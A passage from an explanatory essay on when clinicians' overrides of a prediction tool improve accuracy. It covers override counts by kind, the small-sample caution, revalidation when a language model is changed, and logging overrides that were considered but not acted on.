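| All overrides | 200 | 95 | 105 | −10 |

Together, the 200 overrides lower the number of right answers from 800 to 790. Allowing only the first two kinds would raise it to 824. Banning all overrides would lose those 24 extra right answers, and they can't be seen in the combined total for all 200.

Small samples of overrides can mislead. If overrides for wrong or missing facts were no better than coin tosses, the staff would get 24 or more of 30 right about once in 1,400 tries, so the clinic has good reason to keep allowing them. Coin tosses would get 13 or more of 20 right about 13% of the time, so the clinic should keep counting before it relies on the second kind. Judging the best categories by the cases used to pick them repeats the mistake of testing a formula on the cases used to build it, so the clinic should check whether those overrides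 still help on next year's cases. One doctor may need years to collect enough overrides of each kind, so colleagues should pool theirs.

Overrides made because the tool seemed to give a fact too little weight are worth studying, even though they did worse than the tool. The builders of a formula can test whether the fact deserves more weight. A clinic using a language model can keep a few dozen past cases with known outcomes, rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model, and reset the cutoff if the share of positive answers has changed.

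When an override would change the outcome, as closer supervision might for a parolee, the log can't show whether the person or the tool was right. If a delay or mistake would do little harm, people can write down the override they would have made and follow the tool. They can then check their judgment against an outcome it didn't affect, and they keep practicing the skill that Recht fears they will lose.
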